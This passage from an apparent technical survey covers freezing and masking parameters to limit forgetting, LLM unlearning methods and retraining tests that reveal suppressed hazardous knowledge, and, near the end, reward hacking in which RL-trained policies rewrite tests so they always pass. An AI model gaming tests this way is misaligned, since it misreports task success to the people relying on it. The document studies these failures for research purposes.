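All six versions learned the digits, reaching 80% to 82%. Each test used 20 photograph classes, so guessing would give 5%. The versions that kept the connections lost almost all of the old skill, and choosing units carefully worked no better than choosing them at random. Cutting the connections of randomly chosen units did not help much either, probably because it deprived them of inputs they needed.

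With 40% of the parameters frozen, the best isolated core kept 18.5% accuracy. Ordinary training with nothing frozen, at one-twentieth of the learning rate, kept 32.6% and learned the digits just as well.

Units are hard to isolate in this way in a transformer, the architecture of nearly all language models. Each block reads from the residual stream, a running sum to which every earlier block adds its output, so a change in any earlier component can reach a frozen neuron. Aguilar traced the sources of change in the input to frozen neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. Attention layers, which move information between words, accounted for about 49% of the change and trainable feed-forward neurons for 27%. The remaining 24% came from other frozen neurons, whose outputs changed because their own inputs had changed.

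### How much selection adds in a language model

Since the paths stay open in a transformer, Aguilar's method for language models freezes all the attention weights, which cause the most disturbance, and then the feed-forward weights with the highest drift-values. In the main test, Aguilar trained Qwen3-1.7B on 150 invented facts for 40 passes, at a learning rate high enough to cause serious forgetting. Aguilar then measured accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks and reported the lowest score, for which guessing gives about 0.25. Each mask froze 35.2% of every feed-forward matrix, and each result is an average over nine runs.

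| What training could not change | Worst-task accuracy | Share of the loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 0.577 | |
| Nothing | 0.263 | 0% |
| Attention | 0.356 | 30% |
| Attention and a random mask | 0.426 | 52% |
| Attention and the top weights by RIA | 0.429 | 53% |
| Attention and the top weights by Wanda | 0.458 | 62% |
| Attention and whole input columns (SSU) | 0.487 | 71% |
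| Attention and the top weights by drift-value | 0.502 | 76% |
| Attention and the top weights by Fisher | 0.511 | 79% |

The model learned about 99% of the new facts in every case, so none of these restrictions got its result by preventing learning. RIA is a pruning score similar to Wanda. SSU freezes all the weights that are applied to the same input feature.

About two-thirds of what drift-value and Fisher achieved required no scores. Freezing attention and a random third of the feed-forward weights prevented 52% of the loss, and using drift-value or Fisher to choose the feed-forward weights raised that to between 76% and 79%. The feed-forward mask chosen by drift-value added 0.146 to the gain from freezing attention alone, and a random mask added 0.070. RIA's mask added 0.073, nearly all of which comes from freezing more weights, whichever they are, so leaving out the random mask would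 make RIA's scores look more useful than they were.

Lowering the learning rate is another easy alternative. Halving it with nothing frozen raised worst-task accuracy from 0.263 to 0.405, and the model still learned 99% of the facts. At the lower rate, drift-value's lead over a random mask shrank from 0.076 to 0.028, which is below the 0.031 that Aguilar requires before counting a difference as real.

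Drift-value and Fisher performed too similarly to tell apart on any of the six models tested at this training length, so the main argument for drift-value is that it takes less compute. Both beat Wanda in the main test, as one would expect if sensitivity to moving a parameter matters more here than the effect of removing it.

However, a mask can protect well without locating any particular knowledge. When Aguilar computed drift-value on random tokens instead of English text, accuracy was 0.503, against 0.500 with English. In a larger comparison, real text improved Fisher's result by only about 0.012. These scores seem mostly to find weights that carry a lot of signal on any input. That helps protect a model's general abilities, but it gives little reason to trust the same scores to locate a single behaviour.

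Aguilar offers a rule of thumb for deciding whether to use scores. The first step is to fine-tune once with attention frozen and measure the remaining accuracy loss. A random mask should recover a fraction of that loss roughly equal to the fraction of weights it freezes, and drift-value should recover about another third. If the remaining loss is below 0.1, the expected benefit of selection is too small to detect in nine runs. The rule comes mostly from one model. In 15 configurations, the extra gain from selection ranged from 0.20 to 0.46 of the remaining loss.

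Selection helped more in a vision transformer that had to learn to recognize 3D point clouds. Its accuracy on ordinary images, originally 0.728, fell to 0.097 with attention frozen, 0.187 with a random mask added and 0.440 with drift-value. But freezing the entire original network and adding new units kept image accuracy at 0.725, with only slightly lower point-cloud accuracy (0.868 against 0.882). When an engineer can use a larger model, adding capacity may work better than choosing which parameters to freeze.

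### No single layer holds a shortcut

*LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localization score against another is circular, because two methods can agree without either having found where the knowledge is. It also cites findings that success in unlearning and editing does not depend causally on changing the parameters that localization methods select.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, retrain parts of a network on different data instead of using scores. They add a misleading cue to image datasets that nearly always matches the label. In one dataset, each photograph has a handwritten digit in the corner that indicates its class. They also make a clean version in which the cue predicts nothing. Training on the skewed version raises the error rate on clean test images, in one network from 4.3% to 25.3%. They want to find which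 of the network's six blocks of layers are responsible for the increase.

Their method trains two copies of the network from identical starting weights. At each step, one copy learns from a batch of clean images and the other from the skewed version of the same batch. The researchers then overwrite chosen blocks in the second copy with the matching blocks from the first, so those blocks learn only from clean data while the blocks around them adapt to the skewed data. Swapping the two datasets gives the opposite test. Because the whole network trains together, differences in training time or optimizer settings cannot explain the result.

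No block accounted for the whole shortcut in any of the four architectures. With the digit cue, keeping one block clean removed at most 76% of the extra errors. In one network, the six blocks' separate contributions added up to about 151%, so they overlap and the blocks depend on one another. In a face dataset where gender predicted hair colour, keeping one block of a VGG-11 network clean raised errors from 21.3% to 32.5%. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest that the block was badly suited to carrying the misleading cue, so the rest of the network mixed the cue with useful features and damaged them.

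Keeping the final block clean, as freezing would, while the other blocks learned from skewed data removed at most about 4% of the extra errors, because the earlier blocks adapted around it. However, the final block could undo most of the shortcut when it learned from clean data on top of earlier blocks that had learned from skewed data, which removed between 67% and 88% of the extra errors.

Earlier blocks contributed more to learning the cue, and later blocks contributed more to losing the useful features. Which blocks learned the cue depended mainly on the dataset and architecture. One network learned the corner digit mostly in its second and third blocks, and gender mostly in its fifth. A rule such as "freeze the early layers" is therefore unlikely to work across problems. The study covers only image classifiers and whole blocks, so it does not rule out a shortcut stored in a small set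 of weights spread across many layers.

### From a score to a mask

An engineer can start with signed attribution scores when looking for specific knowledge or its suppressors, and with Fisher or drift-value scores when protecting general abilities.

The next step is to compute masks from two or more separate samples of text and check whether the masks select the same weights. Aguilar divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in either. Two random masks of the size used above would score about 0.21. With 12 short prompts, Fisher masks scored 0.69 and drift-value masks 0.89. A low score means that much of the mask reflects the sample rather than the model. Increasing the sample from 8 to 512 blocks of text raised the Fisher score from 0.44 to 0.76. But a more stable mask is not necessarily better, since the larger samples barely changed how much the model retained, and random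 tokens gave more stable masks than real text did.

A random control should freeze the same number of weights in each matrix as the chosen mask, with the same data, learning rate and training length, over several seeds. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) applies this control to removing knowledge. It sets the cutoff so that a random choice of components contains as many parameters as those found by causal tracing (explained in the section on editing facts). It also includes a random choice restricted to feed-forward layers, which helps to show whether the type of layer matters more than the particular components. It is also useful to add a run with nothing frozen and a lower learning rate, and to measure how well each version learns the new task, since a model may forget less simply because it learned less.

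The scores go out of date as the weights change. After 40 passes through the data, a new Fisher mask overlapped with the original by 0.47 to 0.55 on two models, compared with 0.75 to 0.76 for drift-value. In runs four times as long, recomputing the Fisher mask every 20 passes raised retained accuracy by 0.041 on one model and by an inconclusive 0.013 on the other. Recomputing takes extra computation, and it also lets weights that leave the mask move again. When the aim is to remove knowledge, recomputing also gives early warning of a canceller. In the two-weight example, the signed attribution of w2 goes from 0 to −0.6 after one unrestricted step.

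## Unlearning: making a model erase knowledge and not just suppress it

Unlearning starts from a trained model, a forget set of data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set of data whose influence should stay. Ideally, the result would match a model trained from scratch without the forget set, but retraining a large model for every removal takes too much compute. Developers instead fine-tune the existing model, and the most common objectives for this measure only what the model outputs.

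### What the objective rewards

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, give the formulas for three common objectives. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by minimizing the log-probability of the answers in the forget set:

L_GA(θ) = E_forget[log p_θ(y|x)]

On its own this soon damages the rest of the model, so gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

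L_GD(θ) = E_forget[log p_θ(y|x)] − λ E_retain[log p_θ(y|x)]

Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces the forget term with

−(2/β) E_forget[log σ(−β log(p_θ(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)))]

where σ is the logistic function and p_ref comes from the original model. The gradient of this term fades as the answer becomes less likely than it was originally, so the model collapses more slowly.

In all three, the forget term depends on the weights only through the probability of the answer, so any change that lowers that probability improves the score. Sondej and Yang (2025) point out in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that a model can become less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by forgetting the fact, by forgetting what "capital" means, or by forgetting that "is" calls for an answer. It can also keep all of this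 knowledge and learn a suppressor that cancels the output, like w2 in the two-weight example.

These objectives also have no natural stopping point. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, tested six methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. Models learn about these authors only through fine-tuning, so the researchers could also train the ideal model, which never saw the forget set. As they raised the learning rate, five of the six methods reached or passed the ideal model's level of forgetting, and the best overall benchmark scores came from models that had passed it. Once a model has lost a fact, it can lower the answer's probability further only by learning to avoid the answer, so these objectives can create suppressors even after they have erased the fact.

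### The retraining test

A model can score low on the forget set whether it has erased the knowledge or only suppressed it, but further training can often reveal which. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduced the version of this test that later work has adopted. It defines a fact as removed when the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the correct answer is zero. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights of a model that had fully unlearned the date would not be predictably different.

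Nobody can compute that quantity for a language model, so the test estimates it:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, and split them at random into a larger group T and a smaller group V.
2. Unlearn both groups.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T alone.
4. Measure its accuracy on V.

T contains no information about V, so any accuracy that returns on V must come from knowledge still in the weights. Deeb and Roger checked this assumption with invented birthdays. A model that had never learned them reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T. For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, retraining the unlearned model on T restored accuracy on V to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same training. This held for all three unlearning methods they tested, at settings that reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%.

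They also tested a model set up so that unlearning would suppress knowledge without erasing it. They froze the second half of its layers while training it on birthdays, then froze the first half and ran unlearning on the second. This is a larger version of the case in the last row of the two-weight table. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forget set from about 98% to 35%, but retraining on other birthdays quickly raised that accuracy to 83%.

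A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one. If a model stored each hidden fact in a different place, training on T might not recover V. Facts taught by fine-tuning also seem easier to remove than facts from pretraining. For two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy on invented birthdays. A badly damaged model may also be unable to recover anything. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned material from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. One treated with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on forget-set text, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one treated with an adaptive variant regained 30. Some others regained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Accuracy after retraining is therefore worth reporting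 only alongside a measure of general ability.

### Measuring suppression directly

The retraining test shows whether knowledge returns, but not how the model had hidden it. To find out, Yang and colleagues computed signed attribution scores for each neuron before and after unlearning. Write Aᵢₖ for the score of neuron i at word k before unlearning, and A′ᵢₖ for the score afterwards. They average two quantities over the forget set:

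D⁺ᵢ = mean of [maxₖ Aᵢₖ − max(0, maxₖ A′ᵢₖ)]

D⁻ᵢ = mean of [minₖ Aᵢₖ − minₖ A′ᵢₖ]

D⁺ measures how much a neuron's support for the answer has fallen, and D⁻ measures how much its opposition has grown. Negative values of either count as zero. Because of the inner zero in D⁺, when a neuron swings from support to opposition, the opposition doesn't count as further erasure. In the two-weight example, unrestricted training gives w1 a D⁺ of 1.5 and w2 a D⁻ of 1.5, whereas the intended solution gives w1 a D⁺ of 3 and w2 a D⁻ of 0.

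On Llama-3.2 3B, most of the widely used unlearning methods increased opposition substantially more than they reduced support. With gradient difference, support fell only in the last layers. The new suppressors appeared mainly in the query and key parts of the attention layers, which determine how much each word draws on the others.

These scores use the probability instead of its logarithm, so they all shrink as the answer becomes less likely. This alone makes D⁺ look larger and D⁻ look smaller. Yang and colleagues found the opposite, so this bias cannot explain their result.

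### A penalty on growing suppressors

Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference. At each step t, it finds the weights whose attribution is currently negative and penalizes the change in their attribution since the previous step:

L(θₜ) = L_GD(θₜ) + λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ,ₜ − Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁)²

The sum covers only the negative weights, and the previous score counts as a constant. For speed, the method scores weights and not activations, so Aᵢ = θᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the derivative of the answer's probability P with respect to θᵢ. The optimizer needs the gradient of the penalty. The chain rule gives

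∂/∂θⱼ of the penalty = 2λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ,ₜ − Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁) × ∂Aᵢ/∂θⱼ

and the product rule gives

∂Aᵢ/∂θⱼ = gᵢ (only when i = j) + θᵢ × ∂²P/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

The second term appears because adjusting one weight can change how strongly another affects the answer. It involves a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight, which is far too large to store. But the calculation only needs the product of that matrix and a single vector, which software can compute with about as much computation as an ordinary gradient takes.

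This penalty limits how fast a suppressor grows, but not how large it becomes. In the two-weight example, if the output stands in for the probability, the attribution of w2 is w2 itself. With learning rate η, the penalty reverses a fraction 2ηλ of w2's latest move, so over training w2 moves 1/(1 + 2ηλ) times as far as w1. With η = 0.1 and λ = 2.5, the weights end at 1.2 and −1.2, compared with 1.5 and −1.5 without the penalty. Training becomes unstable once 2ηλ exceeds about 0.89, and w1 is still 1.04 at that limit, so more than a third of the knowledge survives at any stable setting. Penalizing the distance from the original attribution would avoid this, because it would keep pulling w2 back to 0.

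SSIUU does better than that in real models. The table shows accuracy on forgotten questions about celebrities after retraining on 10% or 30% of the forget set, or on 1,000 unrelated instructions. It covers only questions that were not used for retraining.

| Method | Llama-3.2 3B: 10% | 30% | Unrelated | Qwen-2.5 3B: 10% | 30% | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 66.7 | 63.6 |
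| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| KLUE | 57.1 | 63.0 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 47.9 | 22.7 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

SSIUU is gradient difference plus the penalty, so gradient difference is the fair baseline. On Llama, after retraining on 10% of the forget set, the penalty cuts the recovered accuracy from 48.1% to 14.8%. The model also does slightly better on other celebrity questions (84.7% against 81.0%). SSIUU's advantage over NPO, which has a recovered accuracy of 18.3%, is much smaller. On Qwen, the recovered accuracy under SSIUU is 29.4% after retraining on 30% of the forget set, so the penalty reduces recovery there but does not prevent it.

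These percentages come from a forget set of only about 33 questions (5% of 664), so one question changes a run's score by at least three points. The table averages three runs. Accuracy starts at 0% because the test uses only questions the unlearned model answered wrongly. Each question has three options, so a model without the facts that guessed afresh after retraining would score about 33%. A score of 14.8% means the model mostly repeated its wrong answers, which could happen whether or not it retained the facts.

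Reading the model's intermediate layers gives better evidence of erasure. Yang and colleagues projected each layer's activations onto the vocabulary and checked whether the right answer scored above a random wrong one. Chance is 50%, but after gradient difference the right answer scored higher only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. To rank the right answer lower this reliably, the model must still contain information about which answer is right. After SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%.

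Training only the neurons that hold a fact does not ensure that they lose it. KLUE applies gradient difference only to the 10% of feed-forward neurons most relevant to the target knowledge and freezes everything else, including the attention layers, where Yang and colleagues found most of the suppressors. Yet in both tests with 10% retraining, more knowledge came back than under unrestricted gradient difference.

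On TOFU, where the score measures overlap with the correct text, SSIUU again lowered recovery after retraining on 10% of the forget set, from 45.4 to 31.8. It made no difference after retraining on unrelated instructions (21.1 against 21.0). The penalty strength needs tuning. At λ = 0.0001, the celebrity facts came back easily, and at λ = 0.01, accuracy on other facts began to fall.

### Replacing the penalty with two masks

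Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, limit the update itself. Their method, FDCU, looks for the update Δθ that raises the loss on the forget set fastest while obeying two limits:

maximize ∇L_forgetᵀ Δθ, subject to Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ ε₁ and Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ε₂

F holds Fisher information computed on the retain set, so the first limit protects general knowledge. H is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every weight whose attribution to the forgotten answer is zero or negative, and a 0 for the rest. The second limit therefore restricts the weights that could become suppressors and leaves those that support the answer free. Using Lagrange multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, which set how strictly each limit applies, the paper gives the solution as

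Δθ = (I + 2λ₁F + 2λ₂H)⁻¹ ∇L_forget

The identity matrix I corresponds to a penalty on the overall size of the update. The problem as stated does not include this penalty, but without it, a weight that neither limit covers could change by any amount.

Inverting a matrix of this size is impossible for a large model, so Li and colleagues keep only the diagonal of F. Each weight's gradient is then divided by 1 + αf + βh, where f is its normalized Fisher score, h is its entry in H, and α and β set the strictness. Finally, they split this factor into two masks and multiply them:

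M₁ = 1/(1 + αf) and M₂ = 1/(1 + βh)

The split makes the method stricter wherever both limits apply. With the paper's settings of α = 50 and β = 20, a weight with f = 1 and h = 1 keeps 1/1071 of its gradient, compared with 1/71 before the split.

With β = 20, the second mask scales the gradients of the potential suppressors to 1/21 of their original size, although Li and colleagues describe it as freezing them. Under plain gradient descent, this comes close to freezing. The two-weight example ends at w1 = 0.14 and w2 = −0.14, with about 5% of the knowledge left. Under Adam, the weight may move about as far as it would without the mask, because Adam's rescaling cancels any constant factor. Setting the gradients to exactly zero, or applying the mask to Adam's finished step, would avoid this.

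A weight that the mask leaves free can also become a suppressor later. Suppose two weights, w1 = 3 and w3 = 1, both store the knowledge, w2 is frozen at 0, and the objective is again to bring the squared output to zero. Both weights have positive attribution, so the mask initially restricts neither. If the mask is fixed at the start, they fall by equal amounts and stop at 1 and −1, where w3 cancels what remains in w1. Recomputing the mask at every step prevents most of this. With a learning rate of 0.1, w3 overshoots to −0.28 before the new mask slows it, and the weights end at about 0.35 and −0.35. The paper is inconsistent about which kind of mask it uses. It says that training generates the mask dynamically, but also that the mask depends on each weight's initial attribution.

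The choice of loss affects the risk too. In its experiments on removing knowledge, FDCU borrows a loss from CIR, Sondej and Yang's method. This loss stops changing the model once its internal outputs no longer resemble the originals. In its experiments on refusing harmful requests, FDCU uses gradient ascent, which has no such stopping point.

The two methods share a loss, so CIR is the natural baseline for judging what the masks add. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions before and after retraining. Random guessing would score 25%.

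| Model and topic | FDCU | Rise | CIR | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, biology | 30.9 → 31.5 | 0.6 | 31.4 → 32.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, cyber | 29.8 → 31.0 | 1.2 | 31.3 → 31.5 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, biology | 31.9 → 32.5 | 0.6 | 32.4 → 33.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, cyber | 27.3 → 27.4 | 0.1 | 27.9 → 27.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B, biology | 31.5 → 32.3 | 0.8 | 32.4 → 33.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B, cyber | 27.2 → 27.2 | 0.0 | 27.5 → 27.9 | 0.4 |

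FDCU's final accuracy is lower than CIR's in five of the six cases, but never by more than 0.9 points, and its accuracy rises less than CIR's in only three. If the masks prevented suppressors that CIR allows, FDCU should recover consistently less than CIR, so these results provide no clear evidence that the masks prevent them.

The paper's ablation, which removes one component at a time and covers only the refusal task on Qwen2.5-3B, seems to support the second mask. With both masks, the refusal rate fell from 91.0% to 88.6% after retraining. Without the suppressor mask, it fell from 90.5% to 81.2%. However, with a random mask it fell from 82.1% to 79.6%, about the same drop as with the full method. The chosen masks produced a higher initial refusal rate, but its stability may come from limiting updates in general. The measure is also crude, since it counts any reply containing a word such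 as "However" or "illegal" as a refusal. And a model that refuses may still have the knowledge, so the task cannot show that the mask erases it.

### Another explanation: damage to shared knowledge

CIR is based on a different explanation of why unlearned knowledge returns. Sondej and Yang argue that unlearning mainly damages general representations, which the target facts share with harmless facts. In their account, retraining on related material repairs these representations, and the model can then recall the target facts again. They compared the weight updates that different facts produce in a small Llama model and estimated that unlearning the capital of France also unlearns the capital of Spain 84% as strongly.

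To test the idea, Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times and retrained each model. They marked the point where the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. The forgetting before this point survived retraining, which undid at most the forgetting after it. This suggests that suppressors are not the whole explanation. A precise suppressor would not affect retained text, so it could form before the 0.1% mark, and retraining should then have undone some of the early forgetting. However, they found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held.

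CIR tries to avoid the damage by projection. The update to a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the gradient g arriving at the layer's output and the activation a entering the layer. CIR collects these vectors from the forget set and uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which they vary most. It treats these directions, together with the average vector, as general knowledge, and removes them from both vectors before forming the update:

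ΔW ∝ −g̃ ãᵀ

The tildes mark the vectors after removal. This is in effect the two-sided projection described earlier, with protected directions taken from the forget set's own activations and gradients. Sondej and Yang remove 24 activation directions and 36 gradient directions and recompute them after every pass through the data.

They also explain why masking individual weights works less well. Since each update is a product of two vectors, the damage appears in whole rows and columns of the weight matrix. The pattern within them varies from fact to fact, so a mask computed from one set of facts misses many harmful changes to others. In their example, masking whole rows and columns cut the ratio of damage to intended effect from 33% to 5%. FDCU's first mask has this weakness because it protects general knowledge one weight at a time.

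CIR's loss acts on the feed-forward layers, where Sondej and Yang locate most factual knowledge. If m is a layer's current output on forget-set text and m₀ is its original output, the loss is

max(0, m · m₀) / (average of ‖m₀‖²)

The dot product reaches zero once the two outputs are at right angles. Cosine similarity is more familiar, but a model can lower it by adding a large random vector to its output, which is itself a shortcut. The dot product prevents this shortcut because adding a vector at right angles to m₀ doesn't change the dot product.

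Sondej and Yang report that CIR reduced post-retraining accuracy by over 30 times as much as the best earlier method did. A ratio that large means the earlier method had almost no effect. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) retested CIR in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* and give more useful figures. They unlearned cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B, retrained the model on 80% of them and measured accuracy on the other 20%. In the table, "breaking loss" is CIR's loss without its projection, MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and MCU is an addition by Xiao and colleagues.

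| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU with CIR's projection | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| Breaking loss | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| Breaking loss with CIR's projection | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| The same with MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The projection prevents nearly all the damage to general knowledge under either loss. It reduces recovery much more with the breaking loss (37.2% with the projection, 55.8% without) than with RMU (50.5% and 54.6%), so its effect on recovery depends heavily on the loss it is combined with. Even with the better combination, the model regains 17 points after its loss on general text had risen by only about 0.1%, so limiting the damage does not guarantee that unlearning is permanent. Some of the recovery may be better guessing, since Sondej and Yang found that the correct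 option was the longest one in 52% of the questions where retraining helped.

The 17-point rise is much larger than the rise of at most one point that Li and colleagues measured for CIR in their FDCU experiments. However, they retrained on only 20% of the forget set, for three passes, with a small LoRA adapter. That was enough to recover knowledge after unlearning by gradient ascent, with Llama-3-8B's accuracy on cybersecurity questions rising from 35.4% to 59.6%. It was probably too gentle to show a difference between the two strongest methods, though differences in models and question sets make the comparison inexact.

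Xiao and colleagues offer a third explanation. They find that most unlearning changes a model's activations along a few dominant directions, which many texts share. Retraining on almost any related text changes activations along the same directions, and often reverses more than 90% of the change that unlearning made along them. In a linear approximation, the share recovered along direction k after T steps of retraining is about 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T), where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. MCU removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the loss, so that unlearning must change the others. Without CIR's projection, MCU hardly helps, leaving recovery at 53.9% with RMU and 52.0% with the breaking loss.

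The three accounts can all be partly true, but they imply different restrictions. Measured gains so far have been larger with projection than with masks on individual weights.

### What a small network shows

In a language model, nobody can see exactly where a fact is stored or how much of it survives unlearning. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies a network small enough to trace. An encoder compresses 16 input features into 4 numbers, and the network then reconstructs the features from them. Two of the features, A and B, occupy opposite directions along the same line. The researchers trained the network to stop reporting B and keep reconstructing the rest.

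In the first experiment they froze the encoder, so the information about B could not change, and training could only hide it at the output. They measured detection by how often an input containing B scored higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Suppression lowered this from 0.853 to 0.505. Restoring one number, the output bias for B, raised it to 0.815. The recovery was partial, and at a threshold giving about 1% false alarms, the network detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

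They also tried a cruder repair that used the absolute value of B's hidden score. This made the output for B much larger, but that output responded more strongly to A than to B, and detection fell to 0.159. A test that checked only whether the B output had returned would have counted this as recovery. Retraining tests can have the same flaw if they measure how readily a model answers and not whether it answers correctly.

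When the encoder could learn at the same rate as the output layer, B's contribution to the compressed numbers shrank from 0.2000 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501). The forgetting objective was unnecessary for this. Starting from the suppressed network, the researchers trained only the 15 other outputs, and B's contribution still fell to 0.0025. When they did the same with B absent from the inputs, B's contribution stayed at exactly 0.2. Training on B's output alone reduced it only to about 0.18.

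B varied independently of the other features and shared their space, so it acted as noise in their reconstruction. With everything else fixed, B adds (σ²/n) vᵀHv to the loss on the other outputs, where v is B's contribution to the compressed numbers, σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how much B disturbs the others. Training on the other outputs reduces this added loss by shrinking v.

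This makes freezing riskier for anyone restricting updates. Freezing the encoder kept the knowledge in place, and training on retained material removed most of it only when the encoder was free to change. Even then, a flexible classifier could detect B with a score of 0.718, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Samanta and colleagues say their results do not establish that unlearning works the same way in language models. Facts in a language model are rarely independent of each other, so training on retained text might preserve a fact as easily as erode it.

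### Whether suppression counts as unlearning

Researchers disagree about whether a method that only suppresses knowledge counts as unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified part of the training data. A method would succeed if it produced a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. They would use other terms, such as alignment, suppression or obfuscation, for refusals, blocked topics and lowered answer probabilities.

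They mainly argue that the loose usage rewards the wrong methods. Suppose a company trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model unlearn it. The model could refuse every question in that dataset and still keep the mathematical skill it gained. A benchmark that counts refusals would record a success, but a comparison with a model retrained without that data would reveal the skill. A retrained model may also still know a fact from other, permitted sources, so the lowest score is not always the right one.

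Ren and colleagues use "unlearning" more broadly. They too define the goal as matching a model retrained without the forget set, but they compare only the two models' outputs, and they include methods meant to suppress knowledge as well as methods meant to remove it. They think the choice between the two should depend on the purpose, since a legal duty to delete data may require removal, while filtering out harmful answers may need only suppression. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, accept suppression for copyrighted passages but not for hazardous knowledge, since people with access to a model's weights can train it further. They find that none of the three families of methods they review achieves true forgetting.

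By the strict definition, none of the WMDP or celebrity experiments in this section tests unlearning. They target topics and facts rather than a known part of the training data, and they have no retrained model for comparison. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a frontier model is often infeasible, and ask researchers who can't do it to name the best available substitute or claim a more modest goal. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors added qualifiers that specify what is guaranteed. Deeb and Roger's definition is a workable middle position, because it requires the information to be gone from the weights but doesn't require a retrained model.

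When a model learned the forget set through fine-tuning, an unlearning method can aim directly at the strict definition. Luong and Chen move the weights part of the way back to their values before fine-tuning, then train briefly on the retain set. This restores what the model can learn from the retain set but leaves out part of what it learned only from the forget set. They record how the model's predictions change, extrapolate that change, and train the original model to match the extrapolated predictions. If the model behaved linearly, this would produce exactly the retrained model. On TOFU, their procedure came on average 3.7 times closer to that model than the next-best method. It changes the objective without restricting which weights can move, but it needs a copy of the weights from before fine-tuning.

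## Reinforcement learning: keeping updates away from reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, the policy writes several answers to each prompt. GRPO then compares each answer's reward with the average for that prompt and makes those that scored above it more likely.

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a hard programming problem. One is correct, two rewrite the test so that it always passes, and five fail. The proxy reward is 1 for the three that pass and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.375. GRPO raises the probability of each passing answer in proportion to 0.625 and lowers that of each failing one in proportion to 0.375. The two hacks together are therefore reinforced twice as much as the correct answer. The same hack will also work on the next problem, where a correct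 answer needs new reasoning. According to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a policy that cannot get enough reward by solving problems shifts to rewriting tests because this gets the same reward with less effort.

GRPO can only reinforce a hack that the policy has already produced. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them edit both. The proxy reward is given when the test passes, and the true reward when the model's expression solves the original puzzle. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat.

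Khalifa and colleagues count every incorrect answer that passes as a hack. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) instead defines reward hacking as a change between two points in training, in which the share of accepted answers rises and the share of correct answers falls. In its experiments, some incorrect answers passed from the start in all three conditions, but in one condition both shares kept rising. A policy can therefore hack at a steady rate, by the first definition, and still improve, so it helps to report both the hacking rate and the true reward over time.

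### What the KL penalty costs

The usual defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a frozen reference model. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy moves away from its reference. The penalty limits this movement, but because it doesn't depend on how the policy gained reward, it holds back legitimate gains as well as hacked ones.

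Sometimes no penalty strength gives the best honest policy the highest penalized reward. Suppose the reference policy earns a proxy reward of 10, the best honest policy earns 20 at distance 4 from the reference, and a hacking policy earns 50 at distance 6. If the penalty is λ times the distance, the honest policy scores higher than the reference only if 20 − 4λ > 10, so λ must be below 2.5. It scores higher than the hacking policy only if 20 − 4λ > 50 − 6λ, so λ must be above 15.

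Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for a workable λ in four small grid worlds. They measured the distance between policies by how often each visits every state and takes every action. In one grid world, none of the ten runs had a workable λ under any distance measure. In another, where an agent moves a box, between 0% and 60% of runs had one, depending on the distance measure and how they built the policies.

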